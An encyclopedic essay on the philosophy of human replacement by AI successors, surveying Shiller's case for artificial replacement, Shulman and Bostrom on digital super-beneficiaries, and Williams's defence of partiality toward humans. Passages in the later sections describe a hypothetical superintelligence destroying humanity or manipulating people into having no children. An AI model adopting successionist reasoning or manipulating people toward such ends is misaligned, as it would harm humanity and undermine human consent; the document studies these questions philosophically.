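# Loyalty to humanity as a reason to call its replacement by flourishing AI successors a catastrophe

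## The replacement scenario and the meaning of partiality

Human replacement by artificial intelligence is a hypothetical future in which humanity ends and artificial minds carry on in its place. It differs from extinction as people usually picture it because these minds remain, and they may live better than humans ever did. Successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), such ideas have gradually gained momentum in recent years, and some of their proponents explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying human beings.

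Many people would call replacement a catastrophe however well the artificial minds lived. Some of that reaction is fear that humanity would end violently, and some is doubt that a machine could feel anything. Philosophers have mostly been interested in the loyalty to humanity that would remain without these worries, a wish that the future should belong to one's own kind. They disagree about whether this loyalty is a good reason or a prejudice, and about whether it could show that replacement would be bad or only that humans need not go along with it.

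### A peaceful ending

Suppose that, some generations from now, people gradually and voluntarily stop having children. Couples who would once have raised a child help to bring up an artificial mind instead. The last few thousand people grow old in comfort, with good medicine and the company of old friends and their artificial progeny. The last human dies peacefully at a great age, and her artificial successors bury her. These successors are conscious. They fall in love, write novels, argue about mathematics and are mostly glad to be alive, and their civilisation lasts for millions of years.

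Most of this scenario comes from *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), in which the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that humanity should arrange for something like it once artificial creatures could live significantly better lives than humans do. Shiller rules out force and suicide. Humanity would end either by generational replacement or by petering out, with each generation much smaller than the one before.

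One of the story's three assumptions is that the successors are conscious. Shiller assumes that humans will be able to build minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including emotion, creativity, friendship and whatever freedom of the will humans have. He admits that consciousness is perhaps the most controversial of these and gives only a short argument for it. If artificial parts can do what neurons do, he argues, then the right arrangement of them should act as a person acts, and observers would feel considerable pressure to believe that it also has experiences. Shiller replies to sceptics that rejecting this assumption does not settle the moral question, and that a better understanding of minds might one day remove their objection. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, makes a similar stipulation by asking participants to consider only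 digital minds whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly that of a typical human.

The story also assumes that nobody kills or coerces anybody and that the successors live good lives. Shiller thinks their makers could leave out ageing, cruelty and hopeless desires, which humans have because evolution favoured survival over well-being.

A distinction from Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, makes it clearer how much these assumptions remove. Going Extinct is the process by which humanity dies out, and Being Extinct is the condition that follows. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or involuntary early death. Some philosophers, including Torres with qualifications, think nothing else about it would be bad. On these "equivalence views", it would not be bad at all if humanity died out because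 everyone freely chose to have no children. Others hold "further-loss views", on which Being Extinct is itself a loss, because of all the happiness, art, science and moral choice that would never happen. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

The scenario contains no suffering and no early death, so the equivalence theorist has no objection to it. There is also plenty of happiness, art and science after the last human dies, so most of the further losses don't occur either. Sidgwick, who cared about total happiness, would have to ask whether the successors had more of it. The only remaining objection is that none of the beings who enjoy that future are human, so the judgement that the replacement is a catastrophe has to rest on loyalty to humanity alone.

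The assumption that the last humans would live comfortably may be harder to defend than it looks. People who know they are the last might suffer in a way that no ordinary disaster causes, an idea Torres traces back to Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*. Shiller replies that the last humans need not despair, since they would have one another and their artificial descendants. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that knowing extinction was imminent would detach many people from much of what gives their lives value. If he is right, it could be harder to grant that the last generation would be comfortable than that its successors would be conscious.

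### The parent and the burning building

In a case from the blog post *Thoughts on practical ethics*, a parent runs into a burning apartment building and has time to carry out only one person, either their own six-month-old baby or an adult stranger. On the common-sense view, the parent should save the baby. In 1793 the English philosopher William Godwin imagined a similar fire, in which a rescuer could save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings would improve thousands of lives, or a chambermaid. Godwin would have saved the archbishop even if the chambermaid had been his own wife or mother. "What magic is there, in the pronoun 'my'", he asked, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) quotes at length.

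Partiality is giving someone or something more weight than a neutral observer would, because of its relation to oneself. On the impartial view, equal interests count equally, whoever has them. Godwin could favour the archbishop impartially because he was counting the interests of the archbishop's readers.

According to the philosopher Bernard Gert, a person is impartial in a certain respect, and with regard to a certain group, if their actions in that respect do not depend on which members of the group gain or lose. Impartiality is therefore always relative to a group. A professor on a hiring committee can be impartial among the candidates and among her own five children, and still put her children ahead of everyone else's. Similarly, someone could be impartial among all human beings and give artificial minds no weight. In the dispute over replacement, the impartial view covers every being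 that has interests, including the AI successors.

Partial reasons are usually agent-relative, meaning that they hold for some agents and not for others because of who those agents are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates this with a phone call to a friend. Perhaps the reason to call is that it will make somebody happy, in which case the friendship is incidental and an equally pleased stranger would do as well. Or perhaps the reason is that it will make one's *friend* happy. Thomas Nagel's test is to write out the general principle behind the reason and see whether the agent reappears in the condition:

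- Agent-neutral: for every person *p* and act *A*, if *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- Agent-relative: for every person *p* and act *A*, if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

Loyalty to humanity fits either pattern. "If *A* will keep humanity in existence, then *p* has reason to promote *A*" is agent-neutral, since it gives the same reason to a human, an alien and one of the successors. Replacing "humanity" with "*p*'s own species" makes the principle agent-relative, so that humans have a reason to preserve humans and the successors have a reason to preserve themselves. Someone who insists that humanity must go on could mean either principle, and may never have had to choose between them.

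Partiality can be a permission or a duty. Lange's survey *The Ethics of Partiality* uses "option" for a permission to bring about an impartially worse result because it favours oneself or one's own, such as giving an old friend two units of happiness when a stranger could have had five. An associative duty requires doing more for people because of a special tie to them. Lange's list of possible ties runs from children, parents and friends through colleagues and compatriots to members of one's own species.

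Not everyone who holds the impartial view would tell the parent to leave the baby. *The Special Obligations Objection*, an article on a website about utilitarianism, points out that always trying to be impartial may be counterproductive, so a utilitarian can approve of much partiality on practical grounds. It is hard to see how this defence would cover the last generation of humans. Parents who look after their own children plausibly leave children in general better off. But if the successors would be happier than the humans they replace, a generation that favoured humanity would leave the world with less happiness. Loyalty to humanity therefore needs some weight of its own, apart from its effects on happiness.

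The fire is also an imperfect guide because the baby already exists and will burn. In the story of the last generation nobody burns, and the choice is about who will come to exist. A second blog post, *Why I am not a successionist*, comes closer to this story. Its writer would not sterilise or kill family members to make room for "smarter, kinder, happier people", but would accept extremely gradual change in which each generation endorses the next and there is no moment at which anyone is replaced.

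### Four things a person may be loyal to

Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, argues that whether and how people ought to prevent human extinction often depends on what they take "humanity" to mean, which depends on what they value about humans. Loyalty to humanity could mean loyalty to at least four things: living individuals, the human species, the human way of life, or human values.

Loyalty to living individuals gives little reason to object to the replacement, since in this scenario they live out their lives in comfort. Some may still mind, such as a woman who wanted grandchildren and loses something even if her children chose freely not to have any. But this objection rests on wishes like hers, so it weakens as more of the last generation accept the change.

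For someone loyal to the species, replacement is a total loss, because *Homo sapiens* goes extinct and no virtue in the successors makes them *Homo sapiens*. Yet this loyalty is surprisingly easy to satisfy. Shiller, answering an objection about diversity, allows that a token number of humans could live on in small communities while nearly all resources went to artificial minds. Anyone not comforted by that arrangement probably cares about something besides the species. Finneron-Burns makes a similar point by imagining a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive but never rebuild. The species would continue for a while, but she suspects most people would ask what the point was.

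On Scheffler's account, as Knutzen (2023) explains it in *Unfinished Business*, people who care about the future care mainly about a form of life with a particular culture and history, and the biological kind alone is not enough. Such a form of life can survive in part. Successors could sing human songs, speak human languages and keep the festivals. It is less clear what they would make of customs that depend on having a human body and lifespan, such as family meals or the care of elderly parents.

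Human values could survive the replacement intact. If what matters is that the world contains knowledge, kindness, beauty and justice, the successors might realize these better than humans have. Toby Ord, who writes on risks to humanity's survival, says that his term "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agent that humans give rise to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, writes that humans evolving or altering themselves into a different species "need not be in any sense a catastrophe". Bostrom is writing there about transformed humans, which is a less radical change than replacement by successors built from scratch.

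These objects come apart in other cases as well:

| Case | Living people | Species | Way of life | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Live out good lives | Ends | Survives in part | Can survive whole |
| Replacement with a few human communities (Shiller) | Live out good lives | Survives | Survives on a small scale | Can survive whole |
| A virus takes away everyone's power to reason (Finneron-Burns) | Suffer a grave loss | Survives | Ends | Mostly end |
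| Each generation starts from scratch, knowing nothing of the last (Johann Frick's case, in Finneron-Burns) | May live well | Survives | Mostly ends | Each generation must find them again |

Finneron-Burns combines several of these objects. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so on her account replacement ends humanity, and a world of intelligent machines without people is no better than extinction. She draws on Bernard Williams to explain why the bodies should matter. It may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or robots reason, create culture and flourish, but it can matter to humans that humans do.

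### Hating it, resisting it, ranking it

People who reject replacement tend to conflate three claims: "I would hate this", "we may resist this" and "this would be a worse outcome".

Someone who says "I would hate this" about humanity's replacement is describing their own attitude. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett held roughly this kind of position in 1978. He found the human story exciting and wanted it to continue, since some of its long endeavours were still incomplete. But Knutzen reports that Bennett considered his "pro-humanity stand" unprincipled and a matter of personal preference, so Bennett does not seem to have thought that it gave anyone else a reason to agree.

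Someone who says "We may resist this" is claiming a permission, an option in Lange's sense. They can claim it while conceding that the successors' future would be better, because an option is a permission to bring about what is impartially worse. In the peaceful scenario nobody attacks humans, so resistance would mean having children, arguing with one's neighbours, or refusing to build the successors. Some loyalists will want the stronger claim that humans have a duty to one another to resist.

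The claim that replacement would be a worse outcome compares two futures. On the usual understanding, if the claim is true, it is true for everyone, so a fair-minded successor looking back would have to agree that things had gone worse. One way to defend the claim is to argue that humanity's existence has value beyond the welfare of the people in it. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, notes that several theorists have recently taken this line, some appealing to humanity's "final" value, meaning its value for its own sake. Even then, the comparison would depend on how much that value weighs against the successors' happiness.

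None of the three claims follows from the others without further argument. The runner-up for a job may hate losing it and still believe that the better candidate won. A village may be right that it would be worse if its young people left, but have no right to stop them. Shiller finds attachment to the species understandable, says he is not claiming that anyone should be barred from having natural children, and allows that humanity may do nothing wrong by carrying on. But he denies that the human future would be as good as one with AI successors, so an objector who shows only that people may go on having children has not contradicted him.

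Calling replacement a catastrophe, rather than just a worse outcome, implies a very great and probably irreversible loss. It also seems to imply that anyone who could prevent it should. In a weaker sense, the fall of a city is a catastrophe for its citizens even if the region prospers afterwards, and replacement might likewise be a catastrophe for humanity but a good thing overall. But this weaker sense requires a victim, and if replacement is peaceful, no individual human is obviously worse off, so humanity would have to be able to lose something that none of its members loses.

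Critics think loyalty to humanity is arbitrary. By assumption, the successors have everything that makes a human life matter to the one who lives it, and lack only membership of the human species. Critics call giving a being's interests more weight because of its species "speciesism", a word meant to suggest a likeness to racism, and Shiller compares love of one's species to bias in favour of one's sex, subculture or race. Applying the preference consistently does not answer the objection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a racist who sincerely holds that his race matters more, and that everyone else ought to agree, can pass a minimal test of whether a moral judgement is universal. The example of the parent in the fire is not enough either, because a parent has a relationship with the child, while most humans will never meet. Williams imagined humans confronting benevolent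 aliens and was still prepared to defend siding with one's own species. Anyone who agrees with him has to explain why being human together gives people a reason to favour one another, and why the same explanation would not justify racism.

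## Arguments that humanity should make way for better-off successors

Few people loyal to humanity would defend a generation that ruined the climate for its own comfort, and Shiller builds his case for replacement on that judgement. Suppose people keep burning fossil fuels, enjoy the extra income and leave a much poorer world to whoever is alive in 2200. Their policy also affects which couples meet and when they have children, so the particular people of 2200 would never have existed under a cleaner policy. Most people think the polluting policy is wrong even if those future people have lives worth living and so have not been made worse off.

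Philosophers call this puzzle the non-identity problem. Without trying to solve it, Shiller states the common verdict as a rule, the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which says that people should not improve their own well-being if doing so lowers the well-being of future generations far more, even if the choice affects who those generations are. He then argues that anyone who accepts this rule should also accept the Future Beneficence Principle, which says that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so by giving up comparatively little of their own, again even if the choice affects who will exist.

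A natural reply is that harming is worse than failing to help, but Shiller doubts that this distinction holds in the far future. Almost any large policy changes who is born, so no government can raise or lower the well-being of a particular person in 2200. It can only choose between different sets of people with different levels of well-being. A rule against lowering well-being then becomes a rule against choosing the lower level, which is in effect a rule in favour of choosing the higher one. He adds that most large policies do both good and harm in the far future, and that if the good counted for nothing, people might have to reject policies that were beneficial on the whole. These arguments make it hard to give future benefits no weight, but they allow giving benefits less weight than harms, which would weaken Shiller's conclusion without defeating it.

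The whole argument then runs as follows:

1. Humans will be able to build artificial minds whose lives are much better than human lives.
2. Land, energy, materials and effort are finite, and artificial minds would turn them into good lives more efficiently than humans do.
3. Humanity could die out gradually and in relative comfort, so the cost to living people would be comparatively low.
4. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are.
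5. So once such minds are possible, humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller calls the conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis. He notes that he could have reached it from the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, of the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. He prefers his own principle because parents choosing an embryo are thinking about one child, whereas a species that founded a lasting utopia would benefit every generation that came after.

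Shiller expects that improving humans would be harder than creating successors from scratch, since human bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair. He adds that even a perfected human would need farmland and living space. He grants that some struggle makes a life better, but thinks designers could give successors the right amount of it. In his view, it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already suffered the ideal amount. He also notes that parents do not teach their children to manage money badly so that they will value solvency more later.

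This reasoning doesn't depend on any fault specific to humans. Shiller finds it about equally plausible that people should also end all animal life on Earth, because the same resources could support much happier minds. Someone who accepts the argument about humans but balks at this extension may be loyal to more than their own species.

A loyalist can grant the first two premises and, in the peaceful scenario, the third. Her disagreement is with the fourth, particularly its last clause. In the climate case, that clause covers replacing one set of humans with another, but Shiller applies it to replacing humans with something else. A loyalist can accept the first use and reject the second because she cares whether any humans are alive in 2200, but not which ones.

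Shiller sees three natural ways for a sceptic to resist the argument that humanity should make way for better-off successors. The sceptic can deny that anyone could build such minds or recognise them, hold that people owe little to future generations, or hold that humans have a value that nothing could easily replace. The loyalist takes the last of these. Shiller replies that he cannot easily see what valuable thing humans have that a well-designed successor would lack. The one candidate he names is naturalness, and he thinks it ad hoc to treat that as a chief virtue. But this reply assumes that the value must lie in some quality. Parents probably could not name a quality of their child that no other child could share, yet they would not conclude that they should exchange the child for a happier one. It is much less clear that a species can matter to its members in this way.

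Some loyalists may prefer to dispute the third premise by arguing that losing humanity would itself be a great loss to the living. That is true for people who care about humanity's future, but the objection then depends on how much they care, and a generation that had grown up welcoming its successors would lose very little.

Like Shiller, Matthew Barnett suspects bias. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he argues that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, probably prioritize preserving the human species out of an automatic preference for humans over AIs that might create equal or greater value.

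### How digital minds could gain more from the same resources

Shiller defends his second premise only briefly, but Shulman and Bostrom (2020) defend it at length in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They start from the "utility monster", which the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. This creature gains so much from every sacrifice that utilitarianism would require everyone else to be sacrificed to it. Shulman and Bostrom think similar beings could one day run on computers. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources.

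The simplest reason is that digital minds would be cheaper to support than humans. A digital mind needs hardware and electricity but no food, housing or medicine. In one illustration, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, or 120 times as much life for the same energy. Digital minds would also be easy to copy, so their population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population does over centuries.

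AI successors might also enjoy life more than humans do. A few moments in a fire can destroy all of an animal's remaining chances to reproduce, while no single meal improves those chances by nearly as much, so natural selection would have favored making the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Designers of AI successors could make pleasure as intense as pain and leave out the boredom that makes most pleasures fade.

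Shulman and Bostrom argue that the conclusion does not depend on equating well-being with pleasure. If well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, a designer could create a mind whose only preference is that at least fourteen stars exist. A reader might equally take this example to show that a life can go badly even when all its preferences are satisfied. If well-being consists of goods such as friendship and achievement, digital minds could sustain more friendships for longer and pursue far more complex projects. There is also no obvious reason why a human-sized mind would be the best way to turn resources into well-being.

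Digital minds could plausibly think thousands of times faster than humans, but doubling a mind's speed would take close to double the hardware, so greater speed does little to reduce the resources needed for a year of experience. It does allow one existing individual to benefit from a vast quantity of resources, which matters to people who think we have a moral reason to make people happy but none to create additional happy people.

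*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. A single digital mind might get more from a resource than a single human could, or there might be so many digital minds that their ordinary claims add up to more. The ease of copying digital minds supports only the second, which is easier to resist for anyone who doubts that many small claims can together outweigh a large one.

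Even people who reject utilitarianism would face hard choices once such minds existed. If a government taxed an automated economy to pay everyone an equal basic income, and digital minds qualified and multiplied quickly, the payment would eventually fall below what a human needs to survive. Allocating the money by benefit would not protect humans either, since the same sum might keep a human alive for a day or a digital mind for a year. Under democratic principles, the digital majority would also control the tax system. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, concludes that humans have a reason of their own not to create beings with such strong claims.

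Shulman and Bostrom also consider whether humans could claim a special privilege, since some accounts of agent-relative reasons (they cite Williams as an example) let a species favour its own members over outsiders who deserve just as much. Shulman and Bostrom want anyone considering this view to reflect first on how people have used similar doctrines to justify oppressing other human groups and abusing animals. A rule of favouring those who share one's social life would sound less like racism. But it would also cover digital minds who worked as advisers or assistants, and many people might have closer ties to them than to humans on the other side of the world.

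### What a 0.01 per cent share is worth

Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend giving all resources to super-beneficiaries. They compare three policies: (A) humans get everything, (B) super-beneficiaries get everything, and (C) super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent. They estimate that C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B for a total utilitarian, and that it may be more than 90 per cent as good as A for an ordinary human.

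The first figure is easy to check. Suppose digital minds get *d* units of well-being from each unit of resources and humans get *h*. With 100 units to share, B yields 100*d* and C yields 99.99*d* + 0.01*h*. The ratio of C to B is 0.9999 + 0.0001 × (*h*/*d*), so C is worth at least 99.99 per cent of B, however inefficient humans are.

The second figure is a guess, and it depends on how quickly humans would run out of uses for wealth. If twice the wealth were always twice as good, C would be worth only 0.01 per cent of A. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to make the world many orders of magnitude richer than it is now, and their guess makes sense if most of what people want costs a small part of that wealth. Two simple formulas show how much the figure depends on this assumption. In both, *m* is human wealth as a multiple of today's, the human population is unchanged, and today's level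 has a value of zero. In the first formula, the value to humans is 1 − 1/*m*, which soon levels off near 1. In the second it is log *m*, which grows ever more slowly but has no upper limit.

| Total wealth compared with today | Human wealth under C | C as a share of A, if value levels off | C as a share of A, if value is logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 times | 10 times | 90% | 20% |
| 1 million times | 100 times | 99% | 33% |
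| 1 trillion times | 100 million times | almost 100% | 67% |
| 10⁴⁰ times | 10³⁶ times | almost 100% | 90% |

So the 90 per cent is plausible for someone who mainly wants a long, comfortable life in a thriving human community. It is much less plausible for a loyalist who wants the future to belong to humanity, since under C humans would be a tiny, wealthy minority in someone else's civilisation.

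A utilitarian may also be misled by how small 0.01 per cent looks. Longtermists estimate, according to Torres, that the universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. On that estimate, 0.01 per cent of resources would support about 10⁵⁴ of them, far more people than have ever lived. A strict total utilitarian who was certain of the theory would still choose B. Shulman and Bostrom's case for C rests partly on doubt about which moral theory is right and partly on the wish to avoid conflict. They compare C to protecting other minorities that are expensive to support, among them the elderly, the white rhino and the British Royal Family.

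Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is keeping the bargain once humans are outnumbered. One idea is to create a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold it. Deliberately engineering a child's loyalties would trouble many people, and they take the same worry about digital minds seriously. They answer that a programmer has no natural default to fall back on and has to give a new mind some preferences.

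Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, shows how difficult it is to defend even a small human share of the population by counting well-being alone. He supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten digital minds, each with 100 times as much well-being. If replacing one human with ten such minds improves the world, so does every further replacement, and the best population contains no humans. The replacement is an improvement on views that rank worlds by total or average well-being, and on prioritarian views, which give extra weight to the worse off. Views on which one world can be better than another only if it is better for someone block the argument, but they make the populations incomparable, so they don't imply that replacement would be worse.

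Hong's solution is to give extra weight to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. He totals the well-being of humans and of digital minds separately, applies a function with diminishing returns to each total, and adds the results. If the function is a square root and digital minds are *k* times as efficient, the best share of resources for humans is 1/(1 + *k*). That is about 0.1 per cent when *k* is 1,000 and about 0.01 per cent when it is 10,000, the same split that Shulman and Bostrom guessed. The match is weak confirmation, because Hong chose the square root for simplicity. With a logarithm, humans would get half, whatever the value of *k*.

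A defender of the theory also has to explain why humans and digital minds are the groups that count. Hong suggests looking for groups whose membership explains vast differences in well-being. If the theory instead treated everyone as one group, or each individual as a separate group, it would no longer protect humans. The protection also begins only when digital minds exist. Hong regards a world with only humans as neither better nor worse than one with both, but once both exist, he thinks it would be worse for humanity to disappear. This reason to protect humanity doesn't depend on loyalty, because digital minds would have it as much as humans do, and humans would have to give priority to digital minds if those were the worse-off group.

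### If humanity is ending anyway

The choice changes if human extinction cannot be prevented. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, imagine that runaway climate change or an incurable virus is about to wipe out humanity. They hold that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" and borrow the philosopher Guy Kahane's argument that, if there is no valuable life elsewhere, the value of the universe depends on life on Earth, and human extinction could remove most of it. They conclude that humans should try to pass on what they can.

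The successors Lavazza and Vilaça describe would be humanoid robots that learned to imitate particular people. The idea is modeled on Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a robot to take the place of her dying daughter. Makers would leave out antisocial tendencies. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest letting a machine-learning algorithm help decide which traits to keep and whom to copy, because people would disagree. Unlike Shiller's successors, these robots need not be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that unconscious robots would preserve only part of humanity's value, but think the robots might later restart life from chemicals and bring consciousness back.

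In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, the philosopher Alexandre Erler (2024) reads the proposal as an insurance policy. He thinks few people would choose extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, acquiring encyclopaedic knowledge without ever being aware of it, and he doubts the value of a world of unconscious successors for the same reason. He finds the case much stronger if the successors were conscious and had inherited humanity's better qualities.

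Erler also worries that preparing successors means accepting extinction too quickly, when the effort could go into preventing it. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, reply that they do not want to hasten extinction and that people can do both. The two aims are compatible but may compete for money. Suppose extinction has a 10 per cent chance of happening, successors would be worth half as much as a human future, and a project would give a 50 per cent chance of having them ready. The project is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent of a human future. Spending the same money on prevention would be better if it cut the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points. As extinction becomes certain, the project's value rises to 25 per cent and prevention becomes impossible.

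The philosopher Walter Glannon questioned whether successors could have value at all and asked how far they would differ from humans. Lavazza and Vilaça concede in reply that a machine-made successor would be further from humans than any new species is from its ancestor. But they cite an experiment in which ChatGPT-4's personality scores and choices in tests of trust and fairness closely resembled those of a random sample of people. This is rather weak evidence of kinship, since a system trained on human writing could give humanlike answers without sharing anything else with the people who wrote it. Lavazza and Vilaça also agree with Glannon that nobody can guarantee that successors would be better than humans, and hope only that human value could continue in forms that are "not necessarily incommensurable" with the present ones.

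For a loyalist, the important difference is that the successors in Shiller's scenario take resources that humans would otherwise have used, whereas successors in a doomed world take them from nobody. Loyalty might even favour these successors if they would remember humanity and carry on some of its work. *Why I am not a successionist* opposes replacement but agrees that building a worthy AI successor would make sense if extinction were nearly inevitable. A loyalist can coherently rank a human future first, good successors second and an empty world last. This ranking commits the loyalist to thinking that successors have real value, but not to any view about how much worse they are than a human future. Someone who supports successors in a doomed world may therefore still oppose them in this one.

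### Extinction by a superintelligence

Lavazza and Vilaça go further and suggest that even a superintelligence that destroyed humanity might count as its "super-successor", because humans would have made it and it would incorporate much of what they had been and done. Erler thinks this unlikely. The standard fear is of an unconscious tool that pursues a goal in a perverse way, such as giving everyone cancer to speed up the search for a cure, and there is little reason to expect such a tool to share humanity's better qualities.

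Whether such an extinction would be bad, and why, depends on one's view of extinction in general. Besides the equivalence and further-loss views, Torres describes a family of "pro-extinctionist" views, on which Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Some pro-extinctionists think life contains too much suffering, and others want to spare the rest of nature. The three kinds of view differ about a disaster that kills more and more people until nobody is left. On an equivalence view, the badness rises with each death and then levels off. On a further-loss view, it jumps when the last person dies. Most pro-extinctionists agree that every death makes things worse, but think things improve once everyone is gone.

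If a superintelligence attacked with drones and engineered diseases, nearly everyone in all three camps would therefore call the killing terrible, but they would disagree about its aftermath. Torres also imagines a superintelligence that persuades everybody that having children is wrong, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist would presumably have no objection if the arguments were good and nobody was coerced. A further-loss theorist would still see an enormous tragedy, and most pro-extinctionists would be pleased.

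The condition about good arguments matters because Torres's superintelligence has a superhuman ability to manipulate people socially. If it won people over by manipulating them, their agreement would hardly count as consent. The same doubt would apply to a peaceful replacement that humans welcomed because their successors were very good at persuading them.

Torres points out that people who say they oppose human extinction may also mean different things by it. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill define "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. If a superintelligence qualified, it could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction in their sense. Torres says this would be more like genocide than omnicide, the murder of everyone. People who use "human" to mean only *Homo sapiens* would call it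 extinction.

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, accordingly argues that if "humanity" means the species, the wish to replace it with something supposedly superior is a form of pro-extinctionism, and cites Shiller's article as an example. The label fits Shiller's conclusion, but his reasons differ from those of the pro-extinctionist philosopher David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm. Shiller wants humanity to make way for better lives, and his argument gives no reason to end humanity without successors to live them.

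Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, denies that he and Lavazza advocate extinction or replacement, since their proposal applies only when extinction is unavoidable. He also rejects Torres's description of their article as exploring "digital eugenics" and complains that Torres never makes clear why the three families of views are the main ones.

A loyalist who regards peaceful replacement as a catastrophe holds a further-loss view and uses "humanity" in the narrow sense. But most of the losses that people with this view usually cite would not occur if the successors flourished, and successors could prevent some of the more personal losses too. The philosopher Günther Anders feared that extinction would make the dead die a second time because nobody would be left to remember them, but successors could keep the archives and visit the graves. The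 loyalist has to name a loss that would remain even if successors did these things.

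## Williams's defence of siding with humans against benevolent aliens

The philosopher Bernard Williams would have doubted that the loyalist must find a loss that everyone could recognise. In *The Human Prejudice*, a late lecture published after his death in 2003, he argues that humans may favour humans simply because they are human, even though nothing outside humanity supports the preference. Williams calls this outlook humanism. Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher known for defending animals, is his main opponent and considers it a prejudice like racism. Williams never mentions AI, and he introduces the benevolent aliens only near the end, after a long argument about what it means for anything to matter.

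### Mattering to the universe and mattering to us

Many people have supposed that humanity has a definite amount of importance in the scheme of things. Williams finds this assumption in Renaissance writers who celebrated human excellence, and in Martin Luther, who thought humans were wretched but that God was centrally concerned with their wretchedness. He even suspects it in Bertrand Russell's gloomy remarks about how tiny the earth is and how vast space is. Someone who feels that human life is insignificant because the universe is so large is still imagining a cosmic scale, with humanity close to zero on it.

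Williams thinks there is no cosmic point of view, so humanity can neither have nor lack importance from one. Things can still be important to someone, and human beings are important to human beings. So when critics accuse humanists of believing that humans are absolutely more important than other creatures, Williams replies that humanists need only believe that humans are more important *to us*.

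A better objection is that the preference needs a reason, and that "she's one of us" is no more of a reason than "he's white". Williams answers by looking at how racists and sexists have behaved. At first they discriminated without explaining themselves. When somebody demanded an explanation, they seldom thought that race or sex was enough by itself, so they claimed that black people or women were less intelligent or less moral. These false claims served to keep the system going. "It's a human being" seems to be reason enough without any such claim. When people hear that human beings are in a burning building, they send as much help as they can without first asking what those human beings are like.

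Williams doesn't think a list of human achievements would strengthen the reason. Humans have literatures and technologies that no other animal has, but it is hard to see why having a literature would affect whether humans may eat animals that lack one. Anyone who says that literature makes humans worth more has brought back the cosmic scale, and insects might do well on that scale because few things in evolution are as spectacular as their diversity. Williams admits that none of this proves humanism is free of prejudice, since a critic could say that people who cannot explain a preference must be deeply prejudiced.

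The usual alternative is personism, the view that capacities such as sentience or rationality, rather than species, determine how much a being matters. Singer holds that killing a human is usually more serious than killing an animal because humans usually have self-awareness, rationality, a moral sense or autonomy. On this view the capacities must be found in each individual, and a newborn baby or a person with advanced dementia may lack them. Williams asks why these capacities should count when being human does not. If they count because humans value them, humans also value being human. If they count because a universe that contains them is better, then personists also rely on the cosmic scale. In *The Human Prejudice*, the University of Oregon's notice for the lecture, Williams says that the critics' mistake involves an attempt "to project human attitudes onto the universe".

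At most, this argument seems to establish a draw between Williams and his opponents. Hettinger objects, in the teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, that people who deny that humans matter more can do so from a human point of view, just as Williams affirms it from one. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams but more or less concedes this. He thinks Williams has no real quarrel with people who value sentience and rationality but happen not to value humanity for itself, beyond telling them that their values have no firmer foundation than his.

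Shiller's case for replacement can start from this draw. He begins with the common judgement that it is wrong to leave future generations a ruined climate, which is as human a starting point as any. Williams therefore could not dismiss the case as a relic of religion, and could only reply that loyalty to humanity is another human starting point, against which Shiller's conclusion must be weighed.

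### An observer who feels everything

Some utilitarians try to correct for bias by imagining an ideal observer who knows what every creature feels and cares about all of it equally. Human sympathy weakens with distance, whether of space, family, nation or species. These utilitarians think that if people could see what the observer sees, they would stop favouring those close to them.

Williams asks what it would mean to take this picture literally. The observer would see a great deal of suffering in nature that animals cause one another, yet Williams thinks there is something crazy in the idea that humans should police nature to prevent it. By contrast, the moral philosopher Jeff McMahan, whom Grau quotes, is inclined to think that people have reason to want all carnivorous species to go extinct.

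Williams then imagines feeling every creature's suffering as vividly as one's own, even for a few seconds. He calls this an unendurable nightmare and thinks anyone who let it guide their actions would destroy the planet if they could, along with any other planet that contained as much suffering.

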